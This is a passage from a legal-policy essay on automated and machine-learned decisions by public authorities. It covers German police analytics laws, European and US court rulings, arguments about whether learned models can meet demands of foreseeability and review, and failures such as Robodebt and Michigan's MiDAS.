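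Hesse later lifted its restrictions on AI in police data analysis, on 13 December 2024, according to *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), a submission to the constitutional court for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The law now requires methods that work reliably and are largely free of errors and discrimination, but it does not specify which methods these are. It allows more complex analysis when the occasion is more serious. The police may make "substantial changes" to the system if the head of the authority or a delegate orders them after hearing the state's data protection commissioner.

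This resembles the supervised-change rule on paper, but Kurz and colleagues doubt that the supervision works. Palantir advertises continuous delivery of updates, and it is unclear who decides whether an update is substantial. The commissioner can hardly see what an update does, since the company treats the software's inner workings as a trade secret. When a research institute examined Palantir's software for Bavaria in 2023, the review cost €430,000 and covered only the version current at the time. The Hesse law also requires the police to log who uses the system but not what happens inside it, so it may be impossible to reconstruct an earlier result after an update or further training. The club wants the police to record at least which version was running and how it was configured at any given time. These arguments come from a committed opponent of the law, but the objection about records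 does not depend on one's view of Palantir, since a court needs the old version to review an old result.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group that brought the original case, has filed further complaints and tracks them in *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. It challenged the amended Hesse law in June 2024 and Bavaria's law in July 2025, and both cases are pending. In February 2026, the constitutional court declined to hear a third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, after the state had extensively amended its law. The police there can keep using Gotham, but the court did not decide what safeguards a self-learning system needs. If the Hesse law permits such systems before there is an identifiable danger, it will be hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment.

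The federal government also plans to give its police powers of automated data analysis. In an opinion on two draft laws for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) objects that they place no limits on self-learning systems or other forms of AI. Under the drafts, the police must avoid discriminatory algorithms, but the group considers this too abstract to enforce. It wants the law to allow only simple matching and searches, which would rule out any learned model that rates people, even a frozen one. The Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a news item of 20 October, still describes the powers as planned.

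More cases are coming in the states. The news site netzpolitik.org reports that Saxony's parliament has passed a far-reaching police law and that the Left and the Greens have challenged Berlin's police law in the city's constitutional court. Their challenge also covers the training of AI systems on police data. Pfeffer (2026) considers the constitutional limits of such laws still largely open in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*.

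### Italy: a rule that people make

Of the courts discussed here, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, used the language closest to the human-written rule. The education ministry had used a program to assign newly hired teachers to posts. Some complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got their preferred posts. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court held that the technical rule inside an algorithm remains a general administrative rule, which people make and the machine only applies. The court said the rule must give a definite answer for every possible case, because a computer has no discretion, and that citizens and judges must be able to know the rule in full.

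The judges evidently did not think they had banned taking criteria from a model, although this passage would do so if read alone. In the same judgment, they told authorities to keep testing and updating their algorithms, especially those that use progressive or deep learning. That remark is a side comment, because the teachers' program was an allocation procedure that had learned nothing from data. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court restated its requirements without insisting on human authorship. People must be able to learn that an algorithm is in use and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overrule the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. A supplier cannot avoid these requirements by claiming trade secrecy. A learned points table could meet them, but the logic of the 400 trees would be hard to understand.

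### The Hague, Luxembourg and Wisconsin

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague rejected the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) without finding that it learned from data. SyRI combined data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government said that SyRI only compared data according to set indicators and did not use deep learning. It refused to disclose the indicators or the risk model, partly because fraudsters might adapt to them. The court said that it could not check the government's description without the model, and that the legislation allowed deep learning in any case.

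The court struck down the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. A person on SyRI's list faced only a possible investigation, not an immediate penalty, but the judges still considered the effect on private life significant. Even if the government's account of the system was accurate, the fixed rules did not help its case because nobody outside the government could see them. An authority that kept the officers' handwritten passenger table from the judges would face the same objection.

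In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the CJEU addressed the loophole that the French decision leaves open. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency Schufa supplied a poor score. Schufa told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. They must also be accompanied by safeguards such as human intervention.

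The judgment does not address whether scores may change or come from a learned model, so a fixed points table and a self-adjusting one face the same restriction. It supports fixed criteria only indirectly. If a French court adopted the same view of what counts as a decision "solely" by algorithm, the 2018 rule would also cover decisions signed by an official who almost always accepts what the program proposes. The CJEU's later judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns the explanation that a scored person can demand.

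The Wisconsin Supreme Court tolerated far more secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing, among other things, a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses interview answers and criminal records to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The program's maker kept secret how it weighted this information. Loomis argued that the secrecy denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not test the score's accuracy. The court rejected this argument, saying that he could check most of the information used to calculate the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

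The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use such scores, which may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A report that contains a score must also carry written warnings, including one that the tools need constant monitoring and recalibration against current offenders because populations change. The Wisconsin judges thus saw ageing criteria as a danger to defendants, while the French and German rulings focus on criteria that change without supervision. Other American courts have been less tolerant of secret formulas in cases about benefit cuts and teacher ratings.

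In the table, "none" means that the court did not require the criteria to stay fixed.

| Ruling | Whom it binds | Ground | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Authorities deciding by algorithm alone | Regulatory power, duty to explain | Supervised-change rule, plus an explanation |
| France, 2023 | Users of the Olympic camera software | Privacy | Supervised-change rule |
| Germany, 2023, before an identifiable danger | Police and legislatures | Informational self-determination | Frozen-model rule, possibly stricter |
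| Germany, 2023, once a danger exists | Police and legislatures | Informational self-determination | None, but special safeguards |
| Italy, 2019 | Public administration | Transparency and judicial review | Readable-criteria rule |
| SyRI, 2020 | Dutch government | Private life | None, but a verifiable model |
| SCHUFA, 2023 | Credit agencies and others who score people | GDPR, Article 22 | None |
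| Loomis, 2016 | Wisconsin's sentencing judges | Due process | None |

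## Why might learned models be incompatible with legal foreseeability and review?

The courts restricted automated judgments for several reasons, which together make a general argument that a learned model cannot meet the law's demands, whatever the wording of a particular statute. The argument has five premises:

1. People must be able to foresee roughly how the law will apply to them, and nobody can foresee a rule that nobody has stated.
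2. The law gives the power to set a rule to a particular authority, and an authority that lets a model set the rule gives that power away.
3. An authority must give reasons for its decisions, and a correlation is not a reason.
4. An authority must treat like cases alike, and it fails to do so if its model shifts.
5. A court must be able to check a decision, and it cannot check what it cannot read.

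Each premise combines a legal duty with a factual claim about learned models. Any one premise, if true of every learned model, would justify keeping such models out of high-stakes decisions. Lawyers generally accept that the duties exist but disagree about how much each one requires and whether learned models fail to meet it.

### A rule that nobody has stated

The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict privacy or free speech only if the restriction has a basis in law. The European Court of Human Rights explained what counts as law in *Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979). English courts had stopped a newspaper from printing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, while families still had claims against the company that sold it. The English courts relied on contempt of court rules that judges had developed without a statute. The European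 Court accepted unwritten law but set two conditions. People must have adequate access to the rules, and the rules must be precise enough for them to foresee the consequences of an action to a reasonable degree, with a lawyer's advice if necessary.

The judges applied these conditions leniently. The newspaper complained that Britain's highest court had relied on a new principle against prejudging a pending case. The Strasbourg judges had some doubts about the principle's precision, but they found earlier authority for it, including a judgment from 1889, and decided that the newspaper could have foreseen the risk. They added that certainty can bring excessive rigidity and that many laws are unavoidably vague. Britain lost the case on a different ground, that the ban was not necessary.

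*Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) is closer to passenger screening because it concerned a secret power. The police had listened to a phone call involving a man accused of handling stolen goods. The government argued that foreseeability mattered less here because the law on phone tapping did not require him to do or avoid anything. The court partly agreed that a suspect need not be able to predict when the police will listen and adapt his behaviour accordingly. But it said the law must still indicate when and on what conditions the authorities may use such a power, and how much discretion they have.

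English law failed this test even though the police followed detailed procedures described in official reports, because nobody could say with certainty which parts bound the government and which it could change at will. The police could also obtain records of the numbers a person had dialled simply because no law prohibited it, and the court found this insufficient too. An authority that starts using a model only because no statute forbids it would have the same problem. In *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the court criticised a law that gave the authorities "virtually unlimited discretion" to intercept communications with other countries, and objected that the public had no indication of how officials selected messages for examination.

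These cases weaken the foreseeability premise for secret screening. They require a clear law about the system, but not that a traveller be able to calculate his own score. A statute could state who may run the passenger model, for which crimes, on what data and with what review. That would meet much of what *Malone* requires, even if the model consisted of 400 decision trees.

The premise is much stronger where people need to plan around the criteria. For example, someone on a housing benefit who is offered a part-time job needs to know how the extra income will count. She could work this out from a learned points table as well as from one written by officials, but in either case only if the authority published it. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983), a case about prisoners' letters, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Prison Act and Rules were accessible enough,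 but observed that the government had not published the more detailed orders and instructions.

If a benefits office used a model made of 400 decision trees, it could put the model online and let a claimant type in different incomes. She would then know the result for each job she was considering, which a lawyer couldn't promise her under a vague statute. She still wouldn't know the reason for each result, so she would have to try every combination to find out whether moving house or having another child would make a difference. If the model were also retrained every night, the answer she got on Monday might be wrong by the time she started work.

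In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained why such things matter with a story about an incompetent king called Rex. Rex first settles disputes one by one, and his subjects can find no pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. Later versions are unintelligible, contradict themselves or change too often to follow, and when he finally produces a good code, he ignores it in his own judgments. Fuller thought that a ruler who fails completely in any of these ways has no legal system. The trees resemble the secret code, because they apply the same criteria to everyone but nobody can read those criteria. The table that reweights itself overnight resembles the code that changes too often.

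### Vague standards

A good defence of learned models here is that much of the law is vague. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart argued that every general rule has such borderline cases, and that officials have to choose how to decide them.

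Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, and standards, which officials interpret afterwards in each case. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article on automated decisions in American government, Citron gives the example of a fifty-mile-an-hour speed limit, which is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. Rules give people notice and make it harder for officials to favour those they like. Standards let officials fit the outcome to the facts and adapt to new technology, and also force them to explain their choices.

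Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time someone has to predict or apply it. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when the same situation keeps coming up, which would favour a rule for passenger screening. But the saving depends on people being able to find out what the rule is. An opaque model is fixed before the passenger books, like a speed limit, but the passenger cannot look it up, so he is subject to a rigid rule without notice of what it is.

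Standards also give people more guidance than their vagueness suggests. A driver can guess what a reasonable speed is because she and the judge share an everyday idea of careful driving. Earlier cases narrow that idea, and the judge has to explain how it applies to her. The model's 400 trees don't correspond to any everyday idea. The use of vague standards therefore shows that the law can do without exact criteria, but it does little to justify criteria that nobody can put into words.

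### Who made the rule?

In the United States, Congress may let an agency make rules only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Citron argues that automation creates a new kind of delegation, to computer systems and the people who design them. Programmers alter rules when they translate them into code, often by accident, though they have neither the authority nor the expertise to make policy. Guglielmi (2023), in *The Contentious Issues of Governance by Algorithms*, describes a similar process in France. When IT specialists turn a legal requirement into ordinary language and then into code, they add many hidden "microstandards" of their own. The authority has usually bought the software from a private company, and Guglielmi asks whether the final decision still results from the will of the official who is legally its author. *The Automated Administrative State* objects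 that agencies hold their power because of their special knowledge, yet are now turning that power over to machines.

Citron was writing mainly about hand-programmed software, so her objection would apply equally to the officers' points table if a contractor coded it wrongly. Officials can also change a rule through a program's settings, without any machine learning. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the US immigration enforcement agency removed the option of recommending "release" from its risk assessment tool by changing the software rather than going through formal rulemaking. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

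European law sets similar limits. In a chapter of Hofmann and Pflücke's *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), Herwig Hofmann uses the term "cyber delegation" for giving a public body powers that it will exercise with automated systems. The EU Charter requires any limit on a right to be "provided for by law". Hofmann takes this to mean that the essential criteria must be in the legislation itself, where people can find them, and not just in program code. In a 2022 case about automated copyright checks on uploaded content, the CJEU held that clear rules are needed even more when an automated process interferes with a right. The *Meroni* doctrine, from a 1958 case about powers delegated to a private body, bars EU institutions from delegating wide discretion and requires them to supervise whatever they do delegate.

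Supervision is hard if the authority knows little about how its own system learned. Hofmann mentions eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, which hired private contractors to build a system for matching fingerprints and faces. According to research he cites, the agency will not see the contractors' training data, so it cannot check it for bias.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, reply that American law can accommodate learned models comfortably. To train a model, somebody has to specify an objective function, which is a formula for what the model should achieve. For the passenger model it might be:

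cost = 20 × (smugglers missed) + 1 × (innocent travellers searched)

The program then searches for the trees that minimize this cost on past records. American courts have accepted instructions as loose as acting in the "public interest", so Coglianese and Lehr think that a precise, measurable goal must be acceptable too. Officials can also reject the model's results, change its specification or switch it off. Courts distrust delegation to private companies because companies have their own interests, which a program lacks. Coglianese (2021) even suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that algorithms may turn out to be more faithful agents of democratic institutions.

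Coglianese and Lehr compare a model to a measuring instrument. When the US communications regulator limited how many radio stations one company could own in a local market, it relied on a private firm, Arbitron, to measure the stations' audiences. A federal court saw no improper delegation, because the regulator still decided which combinations of stations served the public interest. Likewise, food safety officials do not delegate anything to a thermometer when they use it to work out how cold to store fish.

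The comparison with a thermometer has limits. Anyone who doubts a thermometer can check it against another, but no second instrument can show how likely a particular traveller was to be smuggling drugs. A thermometer also directly measures what the officials want to know. In the decision trees, paying in cash may count against a lone traveller but not against a family, even though no official chose that rule.

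The formula is a better answer because it shows where officials can exercise their power. The number 20 means that the authority would accept up to twenty needless searches to catch one more smuggler. Whoever set that number made the policy, whether it was a minister who weighed the alternatives or a contractor's engineer who left the software on its default setting without realizing this was a policy choice. The delegation premise therefore holds when an authority buys a model without setting its goal or examining what it learned, but not when a ministry sets the goal, reads the learned points table and adopts it. In that case the ministry keeps its power, as a minister does when adopting an expert's draft regulation.

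Coglianese and Lehr's case relies partly on *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. They expected courts to accept an agency's view that its statute allowed it to use machine learning. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so American judges now have to decide for themselves whether a statute allows this.

### Is a correlation a reason?

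Coglianese and Lehr concede much of the factual claim about reasons. Analysts can explain mathematically how a model optimizes for its goal, but they cannot conclude from the model that X causes Y. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency doesn't need to make that causal claim, as long as it discloses the goal, the method and the input variables. American courts require a "rational connection" between the facts and the agency's choice, but they tend to defer to experts on technical questions. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that long-term storage of radioactive waste would have no effect on the environment. The Court said that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This deference did not depend on *Chevron*.

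However, the nuclear case and most of the others that Coglianese and Lehr rely on were about general rules. An agency that uses a model to set a safety limit has to explain why it trusts the model, but a passenger whom officers have just searched wants to know why they picked him. The authority can have an excellent reason for adopting the 400 trees, such as a trial in which officers using them found more drugs with fewer searches, and still be unable to tell him anything about his own case.

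However, if the premise means that no correlation can ever be a reason, it also rules out the officers' table, which consists of correlations. Paying in cash doesn't cause anyone to smuggle drugs, and the officers gave it 3 points because smugglers had often paid in cash. If that were unlawful, the police could hardly use experience at all. People may reasonably dislike being judged by what others like them have done, but that objection applies to any profile, whoever draws it up.

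The officers' table and the learned points table also have the advantage of naming a factor the passenger can respond to. A man on his way to a funeral can explain why he paid in cash, but he cannot respond to hundreds of small conditions in the decision trees, none of which means much by itself. He needs a stated factor, and it matters less whether that factor is a cause or a correlation.

Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have judged an agency's action on the grounds in its record and rejected reasons it offers later. Programmers rarely record why they encoded a rule as they did. Citron argues that, under ordinary doctrine, a system that changes a rule without such a record would automatically fail review. An agency could avoid this by documenting its choices when it trains and adopts a model, but that record would explain the model and not the individual flag.

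Hofmann also sees a difficulty in justifying limits on rights under the EU Charter. An authority has to show that it chose the least restrictive measure that would work, so it has to compare the measure with alternatives. He thinks programmers could build this comparison into a system, with extensive documentation, but that today's AI systems generally don't provide this information.

### Like cases and shifting models

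When a model relearns overnight, identical bookings can get different results, which seems unfair mainly because the passenger can't know when the model changed and is given no explanation. Changes in the law also lead to different results for identical cases. A person who applies for a benefit on 31 December may get less than one who applies on 1 January, and nobody thinks that equal treatment forbids parliament to raise the rate. But parliament raises the rate openly, from a known date, and can be asked why. American courts similarly allow agencies to depart from precedent but require them to explain the departure. Most of the objection to overnight relearning would disappear if a person approved the change, recorded it and gave a reason.

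Frozen models are in a much stronger position. The 400 trees give the same total for the same booking every time, which no group of officers can do. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai argue that error and bias are well documented in human administration and arise from both individual thinking and group decision-making. Two officers may treat the same traveller differently, and so may one officer at different times of day.

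Consistency also depends on what the data leave out. A man flying to a funeral and a courier carrying cocaine may have identical bookings. A frozen model treats them alike, although anyone who spoke to them for five minutes would be able to tell them apart. The officers' table has the same weakness because it too is based only on the booking.

A model that never changes can also follow past decisions too closely. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) on AI in human rights courts warns that algorithms trained on earlier judgments tend to reproduce earlier outcomes. The European Court of Human Rights treats its Convention as a "living instrument" and interprets it in the light of present-day conditions, so a model that reproduced the court's old decisions would get some new cases wrong.

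### What a court can check

Citron argues that judges cannot properly review an automated decision without seeing the rules the system applied. She says courts should in principle show no deference to policy that programmers have changed in code, but such policy receives more deference than any other kind because the code is hard to get at and people tend to assume that computers are right. The facts behind a decision can also be lost. A benefit claimant may tell her story to several caseworkers, who type their conclusions into a system that doesn't record what she said or who assessed it, so a judge who later examines the decision has only those conclusions.

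In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein defend learned models by arguing that human judgment is opaque too. An officer who searches a passenger may not know his own motives, or may lie about them if he does. A court can test whether a model would have selected the same passenger under a different surname, as long as the authority has kept the model, but it cannot rerun the officer's decision in this way.

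Suppose the man with the cash ticket sues. An expert enters his booking into the 400 trees, changes only the payment from cash to card, and sees that the total drops below the cut-off. She then runs 10,000 old bookings twice, the second time with a different nationality in each, and counts how many flags change. The first test shows that cash made the difference in his case, and the second gives direct evidence of whether the model treats nationalities differently. The court could never get evidence this good about an officer. Kleinberg and his colleagues want regulation that requires organisations to keep the data and the models so that others can examine them, because they do not assume that this will happen by itself.

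This reply refutes the claim that a court cannot check what it cannot read. But the tests show only what the model does, and the judge also has to decide whether the model should do it. The passenger might learn that he would have passed if he had paid by card, bought a return ticket, or booked a day earlier. That does not tell the judge which of these was the ground for searching him, so she cannot decide whether the ground was lawful. She could still strike down a model that failed the test for discrimination.

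Testing also costs money. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the private interest and the risk of error against the cost to the government. Citron expects them to refuse to provide expert evidence on a computer system because it costs too much for a single case, even if it would prevent thousands of similar mistakes. Courts can also test only what they receive, and in the SyRI and Loomis cases they did not receive the workings of the programs.

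### Questioning an official

Defenders of fixed criteria agree that nobody can look inside an officer's head, but they say courts have never tried to. Courts ask the officer for a reason and hold her to it. If she says she searched a man because he paid in cash, his lawyer can ask whether he did, whether cash is relevant to drug smuggling, and why she let the previous cash customer go. If she gives a different reason in court from the one in her notes, the judge will notice. Knowing this in advance may also stop her from searching people for reasons she would be ashamed to write down.

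An officer's stated reason can support foreseeability and review even if it isn't the full psychological explanation for her decision. She takes responsibility for the reason, and her superiors can tell other officers to follow it or to stop using it. An expert who finds that cash tipped the total across a model's decision trees has discovered a fact about the model, but nobody has committed to treating cash the same way next time.

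In *Algorithmic Regulation and the Rule of Law* (2018), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes "code-driven" regulation, in which people write rules into software, from "data-driven" regulation, which relies on machine learning. She is mainly concerned that people should be able to contest how the law applies to them. Lawyers can argue over a legal text because its words are open to interpretation, but they have nothing to interpret in a prediction from past data. She proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would oblige developers to open a system's design to challenge by lawyers and the people it affects. She does not conclude that governments must give up learned models.

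The comparison between officials and models makes officials look somewhat better than they are. A prejudiced officer can always write "paid in cash" in her notes as her reason, and a court will rarely catch her. Rerunning a model is a much better way to find that kind of discrimination, but it can't fully replace questioning an official, which is a better way to find out what the authority thinks it is entitled to do.

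Questioning is least useful when the official only approves what a program recommends. If asked for her reason, she can say little more than that the total was above the cut-off. This is a practical problem in British law. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026 people in the UK have had rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing. These rights do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if the AI materially influenced the outcome. Huq turns instead to the older *Tameside* duty, named after a 1970s case, which requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. An official who signs off a flag from the 400-tree model without asking what it was based on may breach that duty, even if the flag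 was right.

### The rule against rigid rules

Administrative law also has a principle that counts against fixed criteria. When a statute gives an official discretion, English courts do not let her "fetter" it by following a rule so rigidly that she no longer considers the individual case. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges allowed the ministry to have a policy, even one so precise that it was really a rule, provided it was always willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

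An authority that flagged everyone with 5 points, and refused to hear about the funeral, would break this principle even if its officers had written the table themselves. Citron worries more generally that agencies that automate decisions may choose crude policies because they are easy to program. A legal aid worker she cites said that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Guglielmi likewise fears "perfectly prepared decisions that preclude any human adaptation".

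The bar on fettering applies only where officials have discretion. If parliament has fixed a tax threshold in a statute, for example, the tax office has no discretion to fetter. Officials who do have discretion can usually comply by using the fixed criteria as a first step and letting a person depart from the result, much as in the PNR case. But every departure makes the outcome a little harder to predict, so an authority that keeps an open mind cannot make its decisions perfectly foreseeable.

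The principle also does little to help learned models. The 400 trees fit individuals better than the points table in the sense that they can distinguish a family from a lone traveller. But they still use only the facts in the booking record, which doesn't include that the man is on his way to a funeral. Letting the model keep learning while in use would not help him either, because it adjusts to the results of many searches, not to what one person tells it.

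### How far each objection reaches

The table shows when each of the five objections succeeds. It includes the officers' written table because an objection that also succeeds against a written rule is not a reason to prefer written rules to learned models.

| Objection | Officers' written table | Learned points table, left alone | 400 trees, left alone | Points table that reweights itself overnight |
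|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot foresee the rule | Only if secret | Only if secret | Yes, where people need to plan | Yes, where people need to plan |
| The authority gave its power away | Only if officials did not really choose it | Only if officials did not really choose it | Yes, unless officials set the goal and examined the results | Yes |
| There is no reason for the decision | No | No | Yes | Only if old versions are lost |
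| Like cases get different treatment | No | No | No | Yes |
| A court cannot check the decision | Only if secret | Only if secret | Partly, since a court can test it | Only if old versions are lost |

The objections about reasons and judicial review apply to opaque models, largely regardless of whether they keep learning. Unequal treatment over time is a problem only for systems that change in use. The foreseeability objection applies to both opaque models and systems that change in use, but it is much weaker for secret screening than for benefits or taxes.

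Only the delegation objection could apply to every learned model, and only if an authority gives its power away whenever its own officials don't think of each factor and each weight. That standard would rule out the learned points table even after a minister had read and approved it. It would also stop a minister from adopting a statistician's recommendations or copying another country's rules, and none of the courts discussed so far has gone that far. Hofmann, who takes delegation more seriously than most, thinks the PNR judgment excludes technology that leaves people unable to review a decision because they don't know what information the system used or how. He does not read it as a ban on machine learning.

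The argument therefore gives little support to the human-written rule. It gives considerable support to the readable-criteria rule, at least where people need to plan around a decision or contest it, and to the supervised-change rule almost everywhere. It also applies to some systems that don't use machine learning, because a handwritten rulebook with thousands of interacting conditions might be as hard for a claimant, an official or a judge to follow as the 400 trees.

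## Do fixed criteria make decisions foreseeable and reviewable in practice?

Fixed criteria alone do not make decisions foreseeable or reviewable. Authorities in Australia, the United States and France have used formulas that stayed the same for years, yet some were unlawful, some were secret, and some left people with no usable way to appeal. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a model that learned from past cases, but much of the damage came from a rigid rule that officials applied by hand.

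### Unlawful rules in Australia and Michigan

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. In the scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, the government looked for overpayments by taking the yearly income in a person's tax record and spreading it evenly:

assumed income per fortnight = yearly income ÷ 26

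Suppose a woman had no work for the first half of a year, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no earnings. She then found a job that paid $2,000 a fortnight and stopped claiming, so her tax record showed $26,000 for the year. The formula assigned her $1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she had earned nothing. The department then treated her as overpaid unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes steady earnings all year, which is a poor assumption for casual workers and especially for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

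Robodebt's calculation was a sum anyone could do, and no program had learned it from data, so it would have satisfied even the human-written rule. But the law required the department to establish what people had earned in each fortnight, and an average could not do that. The government conceded this in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared the debt in that case invalid. When the same court approved a class settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at at least $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that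 succeeded the one responsible, quotes the commission's description of a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The mistake was found quickly. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might not fit the legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman described the method in a public report in April 2017. Many people who appealed won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme survived several inquiries and numerous decisions against averaging by the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears benefit disputes. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and each bound the department only in the individual case. The department did not appeal to the higher tier, which did publish its rulings. Each successful appeal therefore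 corrected one person's debt and left the formula in place for everyone else.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. Starting in October 2013, its program MiDAS took the wages an employer had reported for a quarter and spread them over the weeks. If the claimant had reported no earnings for one of those weeks, the program flagged possible fraud. It posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to her online account, asking among other things whether she had deliberately given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, it recorded fraud. Many people never saw the questions because they had stopped claiming and no longer used the account. The agency then demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

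In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court cited a state review of about 22,000 of these fraud findings, 93% of which had not involved fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a program cannot infer intent from an unanswered message. The court allowed claimants to sue agency officials for taking their property without fair notice or a hearing. Claimants and their lawyers had already exposed the problem, and the agency had stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. Victims had to wait until 2022 for Michigan's Supreme Court to hold, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that they could claim damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million.

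### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. An assessor interviewed each person, and a formula turned the answers into a yearly budget. In effect, a spreadsheet added up a dollar value for each answer. The state had fitted these values to records of past spending and then kept them fixed, so the formula was a fairly simple, frozen learned model.

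In 2011 many people's budgets fell sharply. When they asked why, Idaho refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action that it says covered about 4,000 people, and obtained the formula through the court. Its experts then found that the state had thrown out most of its records as incomplete or implausible before fitting the formula to the rest. The state had also failed to keep testing the formula.

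In March 2016 the federal district court held that the tool deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily and so violated due process. It told the state to test the tool regularly and to provide better help with appeals, since many of the people affected could not pursue one alone. The formula would have passed the frozen-model rule throughout. It could also have passed the readable-criteria rule, because that rule lets an authority keep readable criteria from the public.

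Houston's school district used a more complicated formula to rate its teachers. A private company, SAS, compared the progress of each teacher's pupils on standardised tests with that of pupils across Texas, adjusted the result for statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five levels. From the 2011–12 school year, the district used the ratings to help decide whose contracts to end. SAS kept the software secret. The method was set in advance, but it produced new scores each year from new test results.

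The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. Their expert had limited access to the software under a confidentiality order but could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017, a federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct. A clerk's typing mistake or a bug in the code could get a teacher fired without anyone noticing the error. The district also could not easily correct one score, because each depended on the others and a correction might change colleagues' ratings. The German constitutional court later had this kind of case in mind when it warned that even rigidly programmed systems can escape scrutiny.

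The judge sent the due process claim to trial but rejected the teachers' separate claim that the formula was irrational, because American courts require very little to call a policy rational. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, but nobody ever established how many ratings were wrong.

### The French family-benefits score

France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses a score to choose which households its inspectors should check for overpayments. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the current version works. Statisticians took 12,000 randomly selected households that inspectors had audited, and looked for facts that distinguished those with a large and lasting overpayment, meaning at least €600 over at least six months. They used logistic regression, a standard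 method that gives each factor a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Each weight corresponds to an odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × odds ratio

In the audited sample, 18% of households had such an overpayment, so the odds were 18 to 82, or about 0.22. If receiving a certain benefit had an odds ratio of 2 (an invented figure), it would double an average household's odds from 0.22 to 0.44, a probability of about 31%. The main model has 17 factors. For example, the score rises if a household receives the minimum income benefit or has a partner without work, and falls if its income exceeds one and a half times the minimum wage.

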